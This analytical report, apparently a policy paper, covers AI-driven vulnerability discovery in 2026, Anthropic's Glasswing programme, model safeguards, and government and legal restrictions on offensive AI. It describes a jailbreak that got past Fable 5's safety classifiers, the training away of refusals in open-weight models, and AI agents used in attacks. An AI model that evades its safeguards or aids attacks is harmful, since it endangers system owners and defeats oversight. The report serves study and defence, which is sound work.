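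Attackers can skip much of this work, because they can compare a program's old version with the updated one and infer the flaw from what changed. Otto (2026), in *Microsoft fixes over 1,000 vulnerabilities in November Patch Tuesday*, quotes Dustin Childs of the Zero Day Initiative, which pays researchers for reports of flaws. Childs thinks AI is better at this kind of comparison than at finding and exploiting flaws in closed-source software, whose code outsiders can't read. A patch therefore protects the customers who install it but, for a while, increases the danger to those who haven't.

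| Step | What AI does for defenders | What AI does for attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | searches the full source code, even before release | searches public code and, less easily, closed-source programs |
| Writing the fix | drafts patches and tests them | helps turn a published patch into an exploit |
| Installing the fix | helps decide what to install first | finds machines that nobody has updated |

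The last row favours attackers most. An AI model can sort a list of updates in seconds, but a hospital still has to find an hour when it can restart its systems, and AI can't easily help with that.

### Worse at first, better later

If a company needs 30 days to install a patch and attackers need 20 days to turn that patch into an exploit, the company is exposed for ten days. If AI cuts the attackers' time to one day, the company is exposed for 29 days, even though it patches as quickly as before. If AI also multiplies the number of patches, the company has more of these periods of exposure. A burst of discovery by defenders can therefore help attackers in the short run.

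The long-run case for defenders rests on the number of flaws left to find. Say programmers add *a* new flaws to a program each year, and defenders then find and fix a fraction *f* of everything in it. The number left settles at

*a*(1 − *f*) / *f*

If 100 new flaws appear each year and defenders fix a tenth of the total, the number left unfixed levels off at 900. If AI then lets defenders fix half the total each year, that number falls to 500 in the first year and 200 by the third, and eventually settles at 100, leaving attackers far fewer flaws to find.

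Two things could undermine this improvement. First, AI also writes a great deal of new code, and if that raised the number of new flaws from 100 to 500 a year, 500 would remain even at the higher rate of repair. Second, only those who install the fixes benefit. Nobody repairs a system whose maker has stopped supporting it, and each patch for a newer version may reveal a flaw that the old version shares, so finding more flaws may never make such systems more secure.

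### What AI has found and fixed

In August 2025, DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final of its two-year AI Cyber Challenge. Seven teams entered systems that had to find and patch flaws without human help. The organisers had planted flaws in widely used open-source programs. According to DARPA, the systems found 54 of these and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that the organisers had not planted, and supplied patches for 11. So AI could already do a good part of the finding and fixing in 2025. The contest did not test whether anyone could install the fixes on computers a company was using.

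A year later, software companies were finding far more flaws. Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Fixes Nearly 1,100 Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that Microsoft fixed almost 1,100 in its regular update of 10 November 2026, up from an average of about 100 a month a year earlier, and that the company credits AI with helping to find and fix so many. KBY Technologies' *Patch Tuesday 2026* (2026) counts every flaw Microsoft published in its own products from January to November, and how many it marked as exploited. Splitting the monthly figures at the end of June shows when the surge began.

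| | Flaws, 2025 | Flaws, 2026 | Marked exploited, 2025 | Marked exploited, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to June | 580 | 845 | 19 | 13 |
| July to November | 598 | 4,707 | 4 | 8 |
| Total | 1,178 | 5,552 | 23 | 21 |

KBY Technologies concludes that exploitation has not risen with the number of flaws. This is right for the year as a whole, but Microsoft has marked eight flaws as exploited since July, compared with four in the same months of 2025. These counts are too small to establish a trend, and the number of flaws rose almost eightfold in those months. CISA keeps a separate list that also covers older flaws, to which it added 34 Microsoft flaws in the first eleven months of 2024, 38 in the same months of 2025 and 41 in 2026.

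These figures are encouraging for defenders because the great majority of the new fixes closed flaws that no attacker is known to have used. But Childs warns that fewer exploited zero-days do not mean less exploitation, because attackers may be moving to flaws that already have a patch. Neither list would fully show that shift, because a flaw can be listed only after investigators notice an attack on it, and a list of flaws doesn't show how many victims were attacked through each one.

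Defenders are using AI too. Greig (2026), in *Microsoft’s Patch Tuesday surpasses 1,000 bugs for second month in a row*, reports that Microsoft credited Benoît Sevens, who had used Anthropic's Claude, with discovering a flaw in its Outlook email program. It was the only November flaw that Microsoft knew attackers were using.

The Linux kernel's maintainers have seen a similar surge. *Число исправляемых CVE в ядре Linux приблизилось к 2000 на релиз* (2026), an article on a Russian Linux site, reports figures from Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the kernel's stable versions. Releases 6.9 to 6.19 fixed an average of about 500 listed vulnerabilities each, release 7.0 fixed more than 1,000 and release 7.2 more than 1,500. Kroah-Hartman confirmed that these were fixed flaws, not newly introduced ones.

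The kernel figures need some discounting because almost any bug fix that touches security can earn an entry in the public list of vulnerabilities (SC Media, *Linux kernel security faces challenge with surge in CVEs*, 2026), so many of the entries may matter little to most users. Even so, the kernel team published 432 entries in two days in July, and the headline of Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* quotes maintainers calling themselves "completely overwhelmed". People still have to judge vulnerability reports, which AI can produce at almost any rate.

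### A trial on British government code

The Government Cyber Coordination Centre, a partnership between the NCSC and Britain's technology department, tried frontier AI on real systems. Teams from nine government organisations met weekly for a month to scan source code that departments had published. The organisers gave the teams access to models and let them build their own tools, according to the UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab*.

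The teams worked in different ways. One passed each batch of code through six AI agents in turn, with each agent challenging the previous one's work. In one case, an agent downgraded a finding after establishing that there was a backup mechanism. A person then checked every line of the results. Another team ran conventional scanners first, then had a model follow up their leads and look for small weaknesses that added up to a serious one. A third department turned an earlier audit of hundreds of services into reusable instructions for Claude.

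The work produced 407 findings for £13,000 in model fees, or about £32 each. Some were critical flaws that could have exposed data or let an outsider run programs on government systems. The departments fixed all the critical flaws and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

£32 is a very low price, but it leaves out the specialists' time, which probably cost far more. Some of the 407 were weaknesses that departments already knew about and had guarded against in other ways. The government doesn't say how many were critical or how many of the lesser ones remain open. No comparison group worked on the same code without AI, although the organisers say that the models traced flaws from one service to another, which conventional scanners can't do.

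The code was public, so an attacker could have paid the same price for the same search. The departments' advantage was that they knew which weaknesses mattered and had the authority to repair them. The organisers still concluded that "Finding isn't the same as fixing", because the departments found that agents reported possible flaws far faster than people could check them.

They also concluded that how the teams used a model mattered more than which model they chose, because many models near the frontier scan code about equally well when set up properly. If that holds more widely, neither defenders nor attackers lose much at this step by lacking the best model.

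The government plans a second phase that includes code it has not published. Martin describes Project DROMOS, a four-week pilot that officials extended to live government systems, where it found hundreds of possible problems. DROMOS may be the same programme under another name.

### Why installing takes so long

Verizon's *2025 Data Breach Investigations Report* tracked known flaws in devices at the edge of company networks, such as the equipment that lets staff connect from home. Organisations fully fixed only about 54% of them during the year, and took a median of 32 days. That was before the surge in patches, and the NCSC now asks for fixes within hours.

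Even urgent patching deadlines are days long. Greig reports that in November 2026 CISA gave American federal agencies three days to patch two exploited flaws in a Barracuda email security product, and nearly three weeks to patch the Outlook flaw. The agencies have security staff and must obey such orders, but private companies don't necessarily have the staff or the obligation.

More flaws don't always mean more work. KBY Technologies points out that one Windows update installs all of that month's Windows fixes, so for an ordinary PC, 1,400 fixes take about as long as 200. The extra work falls on products that administrators update separately, often by hand. One of these is SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, which had 170 flaws in 2026 and accounted for three of the 21 flaws that Microsoft marked as exploited.

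Jan Schaumann, a security architect at the internet company Akamai, has suggested updating every machine once a week instead of judging each Linux flaw separately. He acknowledges that large organisations would struggle to do so, because they have long testing procedures and contracts that limit when they can change a system. They also have reason to be cautious, because the CrowdStrike failure of 2024 hit the customers who had received an update immediately.

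Sometimes the only quick defence is to switch the software off. A researcher published more than 30 serious flaws in N-central, a tool IT teams use to manage other organisations' computers remotely, along with code demonstrating an attack. The supplier, N-able, took all the copies it hosted offline and told customers to shut down their own servers. It saw people scanning for vulnerable systems but had no evidence of a successful attack. The shutdown may have prevented something like the 2021 Kaseya attack, which spread through the same kind of tool, but it also left customers without a service they depended on.

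Some old systems are no longer supported, so their owners have no fix to install. Martin reports that these systems are part of what the NCSC's Richard Horne meant by "tech on the cheap". Owners can isolate them from the network, restrict who may use them or replace them. AI can help to identify these systems, but replacing a hospital scanner or the controls of a water pump still takes money and time.

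### Chismon's argument

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, thinks these difficulties come from the nature of defence. His *One does not simply defend agentically*, which the NCSC posted in September 2026, starts from a saying by the software security researcher Halvar Flake that attackers' problems are always technical and defenders' problems always political.

According to Chismon, an attacker knows at once whether an exploit worked. AI agents do well with such clear feedback because they can keep trying until they succeed. A defender often gets no such feedback, since a quiet week may mean that a new security rule stopped an intruder or that no intruder came.

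Mistakes also do far more harm to defenders than to attackers. A failed attack usually has little consequence for the attacker, but defenders act on the live systems they are trying to protect. A bad patch can cut off remote access for all staff, and a bad firewall rule can stop a business from taking orders, so somebody has to weigh each such action and answer for it. Martin quotes Chismon's conclusion that defenders "simply cannot put AI to work in the same way attackers can".

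He recommends that defenders start with low-risk uses of AI, such as summarising threat reports for human analysts. He recommends judging other uses by how far an action reaches, how much harm it could do, how critical the system is, how predictable the result is and whether anyone can reverse it. Blocking one suspicious email would easily pass this test, but shutting down a hospital's network at night on an agent's judgement would not.

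The argument is very strong for live systems and much weaker for finding and fixing flaws. A software company can work on a copy, where a mistake harms nobody. It also gets a clear signal, because an attack that worked before the patch should fail after it, and the program should still pass its other tests. This is why the AI Cyber Challenge systems could work without human help. Attackers don't always get the clean signal Chismon describes. In the espionage campaign that Anthropic discovered, Claude reported passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

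### Numbers, computing power and time

People who expect defenders to win give three main reasons. There are far more programmers and security staff than criminals, the largest software and cloud companies have more computing power than any gang, and developers can check software before an attacker sees it.

Defenders' advantages in staff, computing power and checking before release help most where one organisation's work protects everyone else. If Microsoft fixes a flaw before release, no customer has to patch it. A larger workforce helps much less when 50,000 businesses must each install the same update, because one business's staff can't do it for the others. Extra computing power also helps less once people can't keep up with the results, as the British teams found. Checking before release doesn't protect software already in use.

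Chismon's agency, the NCSC, is more hopeful about the long run. In its November annual report, six weeks after his post, it wrote that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own the environment, can monitor and change it, and can decide what counts as normal behaviour in it. But it added that this advantage "is not a given" and depends on investment. The two positions are compatible if Chismon is describing what defenders can safely automate now and the NCSC is describing what they could achieve. They still differ in tone, and in July the NCSC had warned of the "risk of advantage shifting towards the attacker", as The Record reported.

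Britain has set aside £60 million for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a planned national network of defensive AI agents, and £70 million for a centre that will look for weaknesses across the economy, in the hope that AI will help defenders. Computer Weekly reports that the NCSC envisages "red" agents that find weaknesses and "blue" agents that defend against them, possibly without human involvement. The first phase of Cyber Shield is meant to focus on detecting and blocking attacks. Blocking is an action on a live system, and Chismon says the problem of making such actions safe enough is unsolved. The programme will be a good test of his argument, but it has produced no results yet.

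### Teaching defenders' agents to attack

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) make a more radical proposal in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*. They argue that defenders have long relied on a shortage of skilled attackers. When an exploit takes an expert weeks to write, it makes sense to attack a program with a million users and ignore one with 200, since both take the same work. AI reduces that work, so the small program becomes a worthwhile target too.

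An attacker can profit from an agent that usually fails. If an attempt costs $50 and a success brings in $10,000, the attacker breaks even with one success in 200. Zhuo and colleagues argue that safeguards on models won't prevent such attacks, because attackers can run open-weight models and train the refusals away. They conclude that defenders need agents that can carry out attacks, to learn which weaknesses an attacker would use.

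Under this proposal, developers would measure the ability of each version of these agents and release it only to users cleared for that level. The most capable agents would work only inside isolated, audited copies of real systems. Developers would use what these agents learned to build separate agents that can detect and repair flaws but not attack, and could release those to everyone.

There is a good case for testing defences by attacking them, and security teams have hired people to do it for decades. RUSI cites a Stanford study in which an AI agent outperformed most human professionals at some kinds of test on live company networks. The plan for containing this ability is harder to accept. An agent that can repair a flaw has much of the information an attacker needs, so the purely defensive agent may be difficult to build. And if access controls fail once models spread, as Zhuo and colleagues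 say, a staged release of offensive agents can only delay attackers' access to them.

In February they answered the objection that criminals might find AI agents too unreliable to adopt, arguing that cheap automation tends to spread even when it works badly. The attacks of the autumn supported their view. Their figures on ability are less reliable now because they predate the models of April 2026. The best agents they listed fixed 78.8% of the problems in a test of ordinary programming but only 22.3% in a test of security repairs.

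### The letter about a "limited window"

On 27 August 2026, OpenAI and more than 100 other companies and organisations published an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*. The signatories included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Visa and Mastercard. They wrote that there is "a limited window to strengthen cyber defenses" before attacks using AI become far more widespread, which they expected within months. The NCSC dates its "marked rise" in such attacks from September 2026.

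The signatories ask every organisation to treat security as an immediate priority, governments to pay for defence where essential services can't, and AI companies to provide "responsible model access", money, training and practical help. They do not ask for limits on the release of models. They call the worldwide spread of cyber ability a possible "net positive", arguing that no single company should control the future.

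Yet the signatories also want governments to speed up the expansion of "trusted access programs", such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which give vetted users abilities that the public doesn't have. These programmes give defenders a head start only while attackers lack the same abilities, so the signatories seem to assume that closed developers will restrict some access. They say nothing about open-weight models.

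Many of the signatories sell AI models or security products and would profit from what they recommend. The advice can still be good, and much of it burdens them or repeats what government agencies say. But the letter is weak evidence on whether release should be limited, because companies whose business is releasing models were unlikely to ask for limits.

### A large software company and a small hospital

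Data on flaws and attacks could settle parts of this dispute. If defenders are gaining, the same amount of searching should find fewer serious flaws each year. One result from curl, a data-transfer tool, suggests this may be happening, since Mythos found only one minor flaw in its code after other AI tools had searched it. Microsoft's monthly totals can't show this yet, because the amount of searching has probably grown too. If attackers are gaining, the time between a patch and the first attack on it should shrink, and the share of victims who hadn't installed an available patch should grow. The autumn's attacks fit that pattern so far, since they mostly used familiar weaknesses.

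AI can favor defenders in some places and attackers in others. It helps a company like Microsoft at nearly every step the company controls. Microsoft has its own source code, specialists to check what the AI reports, and a way to send a fix to hundreds of millions of machines. It can also spread the cost of searching for vulnerabilities over all its customers.

A small hospital controls almost none of those steps. It buys its software, so it has to wait for each supplier to find and fix the flaws. It can't restart a ward's computers whenever an update arrives, and some of its equipment may run on systems that no longer get updates. It may have nobody watching the network at night. Some of its specialised programs have few users, so their makers can't afford to search for flaws as thoroughly as Microsoft can, yet cheap AI agents have made those programs worth attacking.

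The hospital benefits from Microsoft's work wherever Windows updates itself, and this is probably the largest benefit AI now brings to small organisations. For its other systems, it needs people more than an AI model. The open letter's signatories recognise this when they ask governments to give hospitals, water utilities and local authorities hands-on support along with AI tools. A four-month delay before attackers got a new model would give Microsoft time to publish several thousand fixes at its autumn rate, but a hospital that updates its specialised equipment once a year might not install any of the fixes for that equipment in that time.

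## What restrictions have been tried and what they did

In 2026 developers and governments tried several ways of limiting offensive AI, but none had a comparison group. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from all attackers at once by not putting it on general sale, so nobody can say how many attacks a general release would have caused. The cases can still show who each restriction applied to, how defenders used the time it gave them, and how soon others got similar capabilities from other sources.

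### Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a group of launch partners and more than 40 other organisations because it expected the same abilities to spread soon to people not committed to using them safely. The partners maintain software that much of the internet depends on, so one repair can protect many users.

Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, found 2,000 flaws in its main systems, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6 in an earlier version. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners in June. By July the partners had found at least 129,000 verified flaws, according to The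 Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

That total is hard to check because it comes from a survey of some of the partners, and companies often repair their own code without telling anyone. It also counts every flaw found, whether or not it was fixed.

More of the record is public for open-source software. Anthropic itself scanned this software with Claude models, and it publishes running totals on a dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). The totals below are as of 2 November.

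| Stage | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found by Claude models | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Judged real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 629 |

By November, maintainers had patched about 12% of the flaws Anthropic reported to them. In May they had patched 75 of 530 serious flaws, or 14%, and Anthropic said this was because most reports were recent. That explanation is weaker six months later. Many maintainers are volunteers, and some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to write patches. By contrast, companies using a Claude security tool on their own code patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. They used Opus 4.7, which is on general sale, so defenders got part of the benefit without special access to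 Mythos.

VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, has followed the project most closely. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares 217 fixes with 37,966 findings and calls the result a "staggering failure". The comparison is unfair because maintainers had not received most of the 37,966 findings and so could not have fixed them. The 217 figure comes from Anthropic's public list of individual findings, but Anthropic's dashboard shows 629, and the company has not reconciled the two.

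Other criticisms are stronger. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck compared severity ratings for findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The share of findings judged to be real also depends on who judges them. Outside firms accept 94%, but they count bugs that the maintainer will probably never fix. The maintainers of curl, the data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 reports from a newer Anthropic scanning service. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. Anthropic says it withholds them because publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. That is reasonable for each flaw, but it means outsiders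 cannot judge the programme until long after the decisions that depend on it.

VulnCheck also found that attackers had used only two of 442 publicly listed flaws credited to Anthropic, and concluded that the danger had been exaggerated. But the number could also be this low because maintainers fixed the flaws before attackers found them, so it doesn't establish whether the programme was useless or successful.

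The head start ended at different times for different abilities. Four months after Glasswing began, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which Anthropic's own researchers consider comparable to Mythos Preview at writing exploits. Seven months after Glasswing began, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which matched the later Mythos 5 on AISI's simulated networks. Respondents to the GovAI survey often doubted that four months would be enough. It was ample for Firefox, but they seem to have been right about open-source software, since about seven in eight of the reported flaws had no known patch when the Kimi weights came out.

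### The same model with safeguards

On 22 May Anthropic wrote that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to release a model like Mythos to the public. On 9 June it released such a model, Claude Fable 5, for general use. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Claude Mythos 5, which is for vetted partners, but the two have different safeguards.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how the public version works. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check each request and each answer, and block anything that looks like harmful hacking. Blocked requests go to a weaker model. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests too, including those of legitimate programmers, so that someone who gets slightly past them will usually reach only harmless material. By 30 June no tester had found a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic expects that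 somebody eventually will.

In October Anthropic offered vetted security teams three levels of access with fewer safeguards. In a test of 50 hacking tasks, its classifiers blocked ordinary customers of Claude Opus 5.5 at the first request in every task. At the lowest vetted level, for defensive work, they blocked 46 tasks. At the middle level, for authorised attack testing, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, the same number as with no safeguards.

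Above the lowest level, then, the protection consists of choosing the right customers and noticing when one misbehaves. A criminal who takes over a vetted team's account gets the full model, though Anthropic can at least close the account.

### Filtering Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data

Moonshot tried a restriction that remains when a model's weights are copied. Before training Kimi K3.1 Pro, it removed material about cyberattacks from the data so that the model would lack some of the knowledge, rather than just refuse to share it. According to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026), the filtering lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, compared with 33% for the previous model.

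This case comes closest to a controlled comparison because the model was scored with and without the filter. The filter removed 9.5 points of a 57.5-point improvement, or about a sixth. Near the top of a test, a small drop in score can mean a large relative increase in failures, and here the failure rate doubled from 9.5% to 19%. Even so, the filtered model was far more capable than the one it replaced. AISI later found that it refused none of the tasks it was given and could take over some networks with standard protections.

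The effect was probably modest because hacking draws heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted the model to have. A stricter filter might remove more of the hacking ability, but also more of the useful ability. The gap is also not permanent, because anyone with the weights can train the model on what Moonshot left out. That takes some skill and money, so the filter may hinder casual users more than organised groups. The figures are Moonshot's own and come from a test, and nobody has measured whether attackers found the model less useful.

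### Taking down ARTEX

ARTEX, the framework behind many of the autumn's attacks, disappeared from GitHub, the main software-sharing site, on 8 October after reports of abuse. The Hacker News' *FBI Warns Hackers Are Using Autonomous AI to Attack Government* (2026) cites a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between 1 June and 24 November, of which 7,596 first appeared after the takedown.

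There were 831 panels in the roughly three months after the July release, and nine times as many in the following seven weeks. The takedown came too late to stop the spread, because anyone who had already downloaded ARTEX could pass on a copy. Publicity about the attacks may also have led more people to look for the program.

However, the count includes not only attackers but also researchers and authorised testers, many of whom probably installed ARTEX in October and November because it was in the news. One person can also be counted several times by moving the program to a new address, which may partly explain why the FBI cited only about 1,600 visible panels in early November. ARTEX was already gaining users when the code was taken down, so it might have spread faster without the takedown.

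The timing of ARTEX's takedown might have mattered more than the takedown itself. Attackers adopted ARTEX within weeks of its release, while GitHub hosted it for more than two months. But a faster removal would still have left attackers with the other frameworks, four of which CISA names, and the AI models that carry out the attacks.

### The export order of June 2026

Three days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department ordered it to block all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not immediately check its customers' nationalities, so it switched off both models for everyone.

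Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. People disagree about how serious it was. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) cites reports that it exposed unrestricted abilities, such as finding unknown flaws and writing working exploits. Anthropic says that the model found only a few minor flaws and demonstrated an exploit for one of them. It also says that every other model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot. If Anthropic is right, the order withheld only abilities that attackers could get from a Chinese company. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but it worked through the evidence with Amazon and the government, and the government lifted the order after 18 days.

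The order had some clear effects. Vetted American defenders lost access to Mythos 5 for two weeks, until the government restored it for some of them on 26 June, and foreign partners waited longer. Companies that had built Fable 5 into their work had to stop using it. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also interrupts ordinary programming more often. It also promised the government earlier access to future models. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

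It is not known whether the order prevented any attack. Eighteen days is too short for public counts to show a change in attacks, and the model had been on sale for only three days before the order.

Woodward and Rogoyski note that this was the first time a government had used export controls to restrict access to a running model, rather than shipments of chips or transfers of weights. American law had not generally treated foreign customers' remote use of software as an export. France's president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight. Such fears make open-weight models more attractive abroad.

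### The White House framework

An executive order of 2 June had set up a less restrictive system, in which developers could choose to give the government early access to advanced models for cyber testing. *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the AI industry's supporters delayed and altered the order so that government reviews would not hold up releases. The administration later made a second, non-public agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic and others on testing models before release.

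The framework that fills in the details was ready in August, but outsiders know it only through leaks. On 5 August, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) quoted three unnamed people as saying that the framework would not apply to open-weight models. *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* (Hess, 2026) described the exemption as covering American open-weight models and added that the White House had no plans to publish the text. Eight days later, *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (PYMNTS, 2026) relayed a WIRED report that open models could be included once they matched the most advanced models.

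The two reports could describe a change of policy, or a single policy that exempted open models only because none was advanced enough yet. Nobody can tell which without the framework's text. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that the text was still unpublished in September, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) found the same on 13 October. Conner calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system, which is accurate if companies believe that a refusal could bring another order like the one in June.

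It is also unknown whether the framework has delayed or changed any release. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI rated in its highest category of cyber risk, went on sale in November with tighter safeguards than the version AISI had tested. Outside testing before release may have contributed to the tighter safeguards, but OpenAI might have added them without it.

Evaluators can test an open-weight model before its weights are released, even when the developer is Chinese. AISI and CAISI published their assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, after Moonshot had opened the model to customers and four days before its promised deadline for releasing the weights. They could warn people about the model but had no power to delay the release.

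### What export controls can reach

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce these risks, but only at the right chokepoints. American export rules generally don't cover publicly available software. The Biden administration issued a framework in January 2025 that would have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models, but not open ones. The Trump administration withdrew it that May, before its main obligations took effect.

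Woodward and Rogoyski compare open weights with the encryption software of the 1990s. The US government classed strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, but software that people can copy for almost nothing is very hard to keep inside a border. Knowledge of encryption spread through academic papers and free software, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the restrictions.

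The comparison with encryption fits model weights better than it fits hardware. Any home computer of the 1990s could run an encryption program, but Kimi K3 needs about 20 data-centre chips. A government that controls chips, or the companies that rent them out, therefore still has some influence over who can run the model at scale. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Those controls may have slowed Moonshot's training of Kimi K3, but they did not prevent it. They also do not restrict small models that run on a laptop.

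An export rule could also require an American developer to get a licence before publishing weights. Like the June order, it would apply before copies exist. But the leading open-weight models of 2026 came from China, where an American licence requirement has no direct force.

### European and state law

The European Union's AI Act (2024) goes furthest in covering open-weight models. It exempts free and open-source models from some documentation requirements unless they pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes of any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The European Commission can also place a model in this category based on its capabilities. Developers of models in the category must test them, including by attacking their safeguards, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models against theft. An industry code accompanying the Act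 names cyber offence as one of the risks to assess.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission power to enforce them from August 2026. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order a model off the European market. Such an order would end access to a closed model. It could also close an open-weight model's official download page in Europe, but all existing copies would still work.

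California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model, ten times the European figure. They must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. The largest must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks. The state can fine developers but can't block a release. The law counts a cyberattack as a catastrophic risk only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. An attack in which a person picks the targets and supervises the agents, as people did in most of the autumn's attacks, might fall outside that definition however large the damage.

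New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, follows much the same design but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it did not affect the attacks of 2026.

A rough calculation suggests which of these laws could apply to the Chinese models. A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations for each active parameter and each token of training text:

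operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters at a time, so it would pass the European threshold after training on about 16 trillion tokens and the Californian one after about 160 trillion. Developers usually train large models on tens of trillions of tokens, so Kimi K3 is probably above the European threshold and below the Californian one. GLM-5.3, with 40 billion active parameters, would need about 42 trillion tokens to reach even the European threshold. These estimates leave out some later stages of training, which have come to use more computing power, so the true totals could be higher. Still, a model can apparently become good at writing exploits with too little computing power to count as advanced under California's law.

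### Who can restrict a Chinese model

Most of these measures bind American companies, or only the companies that agreed to them.

| Measure | Whom it binds | Open-weight models | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House framework | developers that take part | reported as exempt, then as included | none known |
| June export order | Anthropic | not affected | yes, through licences |
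| EU AI Act | anyone who puts a model on the EU market | covered if they pose systemic risk | can order withdrawal in the EU |
| SB 53 | developers above 10^26 operations | covered | none |

The European law is the only one of the four that clearly reaches a Chinese open-weight developer, and its effect depends on whether that developer cares about the European market. A company with customers or offices in Europe has a reason to comply. One that only posts its weights online has less to lose, and a fine is hard to collect if it has no assets in the EU.

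Developers voluntarily imposed the two known restrictions on leading Chinese open-weight models in 2026. Moonshot filtered its training data, and Z.ai delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights by about two weeks to strengthen its safeguards. China's government has the most direct power over both companies. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that Beijing already controls some technology exports and could restrict future models, for instance if somebody used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests.

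## The arguments for and against restricting public models

In July 2026 there was a public dispute in the United States over the future of open-weight models. Some officials were reportedly considering banning American companies from using Chinese models. On 24 July, 32 technology companies and industry organisations asked policymakers to support open weights and avoid premature restrictions, according to Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026). Three days later Dario Amodei, who leads Anthropic, replied on its behalf that the company had never advocated a ban, but that all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should go through mandatory safety tests before release.

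The two sides are closer than they appear in this exchange. The signatories accepted that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", and Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. They disagree about how much a developer should have to show before publishing a capable model.

Critics may argue that a restriction is wrong because it does more harm than it prevents, or useless because attackers can get the same ability elsewhere. They may also argue that it would have worked earlier but is too late now that somebody has published a comparable model.

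### A release that nobody can undo

Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) call open-weight releases "one-directional" in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't recall them once released. The researchers work for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.ai, which develops the GLM models, so a company that publishes its own weights accepts this point. They conclude that open-weight developers should act on warning signs earlier than closed developers do, because they can't add safeguards after release.

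This asymmetry can make it worth waiting even when the expected benefits of publishing at once exceed the expected damage. Suppose a model would bring $2 billion of benefits a year for three years, with a 10% chance that attackers would use it to cause $30 billion of damage. Publishing at once has an expected value of $3 billion, which is $6 billion of benefits minus $3 billion of expected damage. If six months of testing would reveal whether the model is dangerous, the developer could give up the first $1 billion of benefits and publish the model only if it is safe. The expected value would then be $4.5 billion, which is 90% of the remaining $5 billion.

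The example assumes that waiting will show whether the model is safe. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites a warning by David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. If the developer knows no more after six months than before, it has mostly lost time.

The argument from irreversibility is also weaker once somebody has published a comparable model, because withholding another one doesn't make the first unavailable. The argument is strongest for the first open-weight model to reach a new level of ability.

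### Whether a delay prevents harm or postpones it

Security researchers usually tell a software company about a flaw before they tell the public, so the company has time to fix it. Thinking Machines, which has published two open-weight models, applies the same reasoning to AI in *A Safe Path to Open Weights*. It wants defenders to have access to capable models before everyone else.

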